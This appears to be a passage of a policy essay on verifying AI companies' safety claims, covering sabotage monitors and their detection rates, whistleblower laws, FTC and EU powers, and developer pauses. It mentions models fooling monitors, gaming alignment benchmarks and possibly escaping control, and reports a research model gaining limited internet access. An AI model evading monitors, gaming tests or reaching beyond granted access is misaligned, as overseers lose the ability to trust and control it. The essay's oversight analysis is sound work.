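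Companies do have a legitimate security reason to limit access. METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems earlier that year. In one, thieves stole a digital key and used a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In the other, attackers tried to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it counted both attacks as near misses.

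### What outsiders would need to see

If a company reports that it monitored 10,000 internal tasks and found no sabotage, an outsider can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the monitor catches every attempt. If it catches only 30 percent of attempts, the bound weakens to 1 in 1,000. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from such a report unless the company also publishes the share of attempts its monitor catches.

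To let a stranger test a claim about its models, a company would have to disclose at least:

- the claim itself, stated precisely enough that some result would refute it
- how many tasks or tests it looked at, including the ones that went badly
- how often its monitors miss deliberate attempts to fool them, and which uses of the model they don't cover
- records of incidents, with the model's reasoning where there is any
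- how much more capable its best internal model is than anything it sells

Outsiders can review some AI claims without companies revealing their designs. In November 2026, OpenAI published a history of how well its base models predict unseen text. METR, working from outside OpenAI, used those figures to calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that prediction errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

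A disclosure is less useful when nobody agrees on how to interpret it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because it was trained to do well on such tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and let evaluators try to falsify them. The four claims at OpenAI follow this pattern. One recorded attempt at subversion would refute the claim that none has occurred, but a lack of recorded attempts would prove little unless the claim about detectability is also true.

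### The statement on Anthropic

Outsiders often have to argue about a company's conduct because they cannot test its models. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center counted over 1,000 signers within a week, including Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers were safety researchers, and others want AI to develop faster.

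In their statement, the organizers pointed out that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new versions of its policy. They also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The warnings are public, and METR's estimate supports the claim that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research.

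"Racing" is harder to check, because it is partly a claim about motive. Anthropic says it redacted METR's report to avoid speeding up other developers, but a company would do that whether it was worried about a race or trying to win one. Internal plans could help settle the matter, for example by showing whether Anthropic ever delayed a model over safety when a rival was close behind.

Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" depends on the standard. It could be more careful than every competitor and still be unsafe if nobody yet knows how to build the kind of AI it develops safely. A thousand signatures do not settle the question, particularly when the signers disagree about how dangerous AI is. It would be more useful to know what Anthropic would have to do for the organizers to withdraw the statement.

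People could assess the safety of the colliders from the evidence alone, without considering the scientists' character. John Ellis's confidence that the safety reviews were a foregone conclusion did not change the evidence from white dwarfs. But when a company withholds the evidence, the public has to rely partly on its honesty, and a broken commitment is relevant to judging that honesty, though it is not direct evidence of how likely the company's models are to cause a disaster.

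### Insiders who want to speak

Employees can see much of what outsiders can't, but they may risk their money or their jobs by speaking about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares were about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired that April, said this was partly because he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

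In June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four who still worked there signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers of AI break no law. They asked companies to:

- stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk
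- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish someone who reveals confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed

The last request is the most contentious, because it would leave one employee to judge whether the channels had failed, and the company would bear the damage if that employee was wrong.

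California has since turned part of this into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

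The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who comes across something alarming while working on a different project has to rely on older California law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. The act does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

The European rules protect more people than California's but cover fewer subjects. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of its AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and it requires an employer who punishes them to prove that the report was not the reason. It can also protect someone who goes public, if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive covers only breaches, so a danger that the AI Act does not address might not qualify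 in Europe, though it would in California.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report AI security flaws or dangers to the public, and it would stop employers from using contracts to remove those rights. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

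The best-known complaint so far relied on older law. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate whether OpenAI's contracts illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. No one seems to have publicly invoked the new California or European protections against an AI developer, but employees may have used them privately, since a successful report can stay confidential. From 2027 the California attorney general has to publish anonymized summaries of reports, which should show whether employees use the law.

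An insider's warning needs the same checks as anyone else's. An employee may see one alarming test and not the fifty that contradicted it, and a former employee may be working for a rival. But employees whose shares will be worth a fortune if the company succeeds have a reason to stay quiet, so someone who gives up those shares to speak deserves a careful hearing.

### What regulators can compel

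The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies without their permission. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

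These are largely the powers that Eric Johnson wanted judges to use on CERN, to question physicists under oath and read their internal documents. Unlike CERN, an American AI company has no treaty immunity, and the commission doesn't need to show that a disaster is likely before it asks questions. If a company resists, the commission can ask a court to enforce its demand.

But the commission looks for unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertised a monitor as reliable when its own tests showed that the monitor missed most attacks, the commission could pursue that as deception. A law against misleading customers would be harder to apply to a company that told them its next model might kill everyone. The commission would also have to frame its case as one of injury to consumers, and it would generally need a court order to stop a product quickly. Most of what it collects stays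 confidential, so outsiders may learn little unless it brings a case.

The European Commission has more direct authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a company to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It has limited authority over a model that only employees in California use.

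### When a developer stops itself

The clearest halts so far were OpenAI's own decisions. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. On September 20, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on October 1. Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety.

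These pauses show that a company can stop work even with rivals close behind. But OpenAI itself decided that the September incident was serious enough to justify a pause, how much work to stop, what to fix and when the fixes were good enough. No outside body had to approve the restart, and the embedded assessors had not yet begun. If OpenAI had decided to carry on, outsiders might never have heard about the incident.

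The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can delay the release of a model, and Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings. This authority is closer to a power to stop the work than anything the collider panels had. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and delaying a release would be too late to prevent an accident during training.

### Why physics may be a poor model

Physicists at different laboratories competed for discoveries, but they could publish a safety calculation without helping a rival build a collider. An AI company's best evidence about danger is often also useful for building a better model. A rule that reviewers must publish everything would either drive companies away from review or spread the capabilities people worry about.

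Critics of the colliders also had little to gain except attention. In AI, both sides have interests at stake. Developers want to sell their products, and some may benefit from alarming claims, which make those products sound powerful or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Safety groups depend on donors who already believe in the danger. A review panel would probably need some of these people for their expertise, but it might not agree on anything if it included all of them.

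RHIC and the LHC had start dates, so a review could in principle finish before the risk began. AI has no comparable start date, because a model might become dangerous during training, after staff begin to use it, or only when a customer connects it to other software. METR's verdict on the models of July 15 appeared nearly four months later, when Anthropic was about to release newer ones.

The hardest problem in reviewing AI claims is that the experts disagree about how large the risk is. Nearly all physicists thought the colliders were safe, and argued mainly about whether the published reasons were good enough. AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ by factors of a hundred or more. Whoever picks a panel of five reviewers can therefore largely determine its conclusion, even if all five are honest.

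These differences rule out some of the physicists' practices. A single review before the start would be useless for a product that changes every few months, so reviews have to come at set increases in capability. This is similar to Rainer Plaga's proposal that CERN stop and check its data each time it doubled the energy. A panel's unanimous verdict would also be less informative than a list of its members' estimates, their reasons, and the evidence that would change their minds.

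Other practices work better for AI claims. Setting the limit before measuring the risk is more important when a company has money at stake, because METR could not question whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold until Anthropic had set one. Red teams suit a divided field because people who sincerely expect disaster can look for ways it could happen, and skeptics can answer them. Reviewers can still publish corrections as prominently as the original claim.

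Limited replication is still possible when a company withholds evidence from the public. The company could show that evidence to a second outside team, which a government would pay and the company would not choose. That team would check the first team's work in confidence and publish whether it agreed. This would not be as good as letting Kent read the numbers. For Anthropic's acceleration estimate, at least two groups outside the company would then have seen the evidence. A government could start with the report that the House of Commons committee has already asked for.
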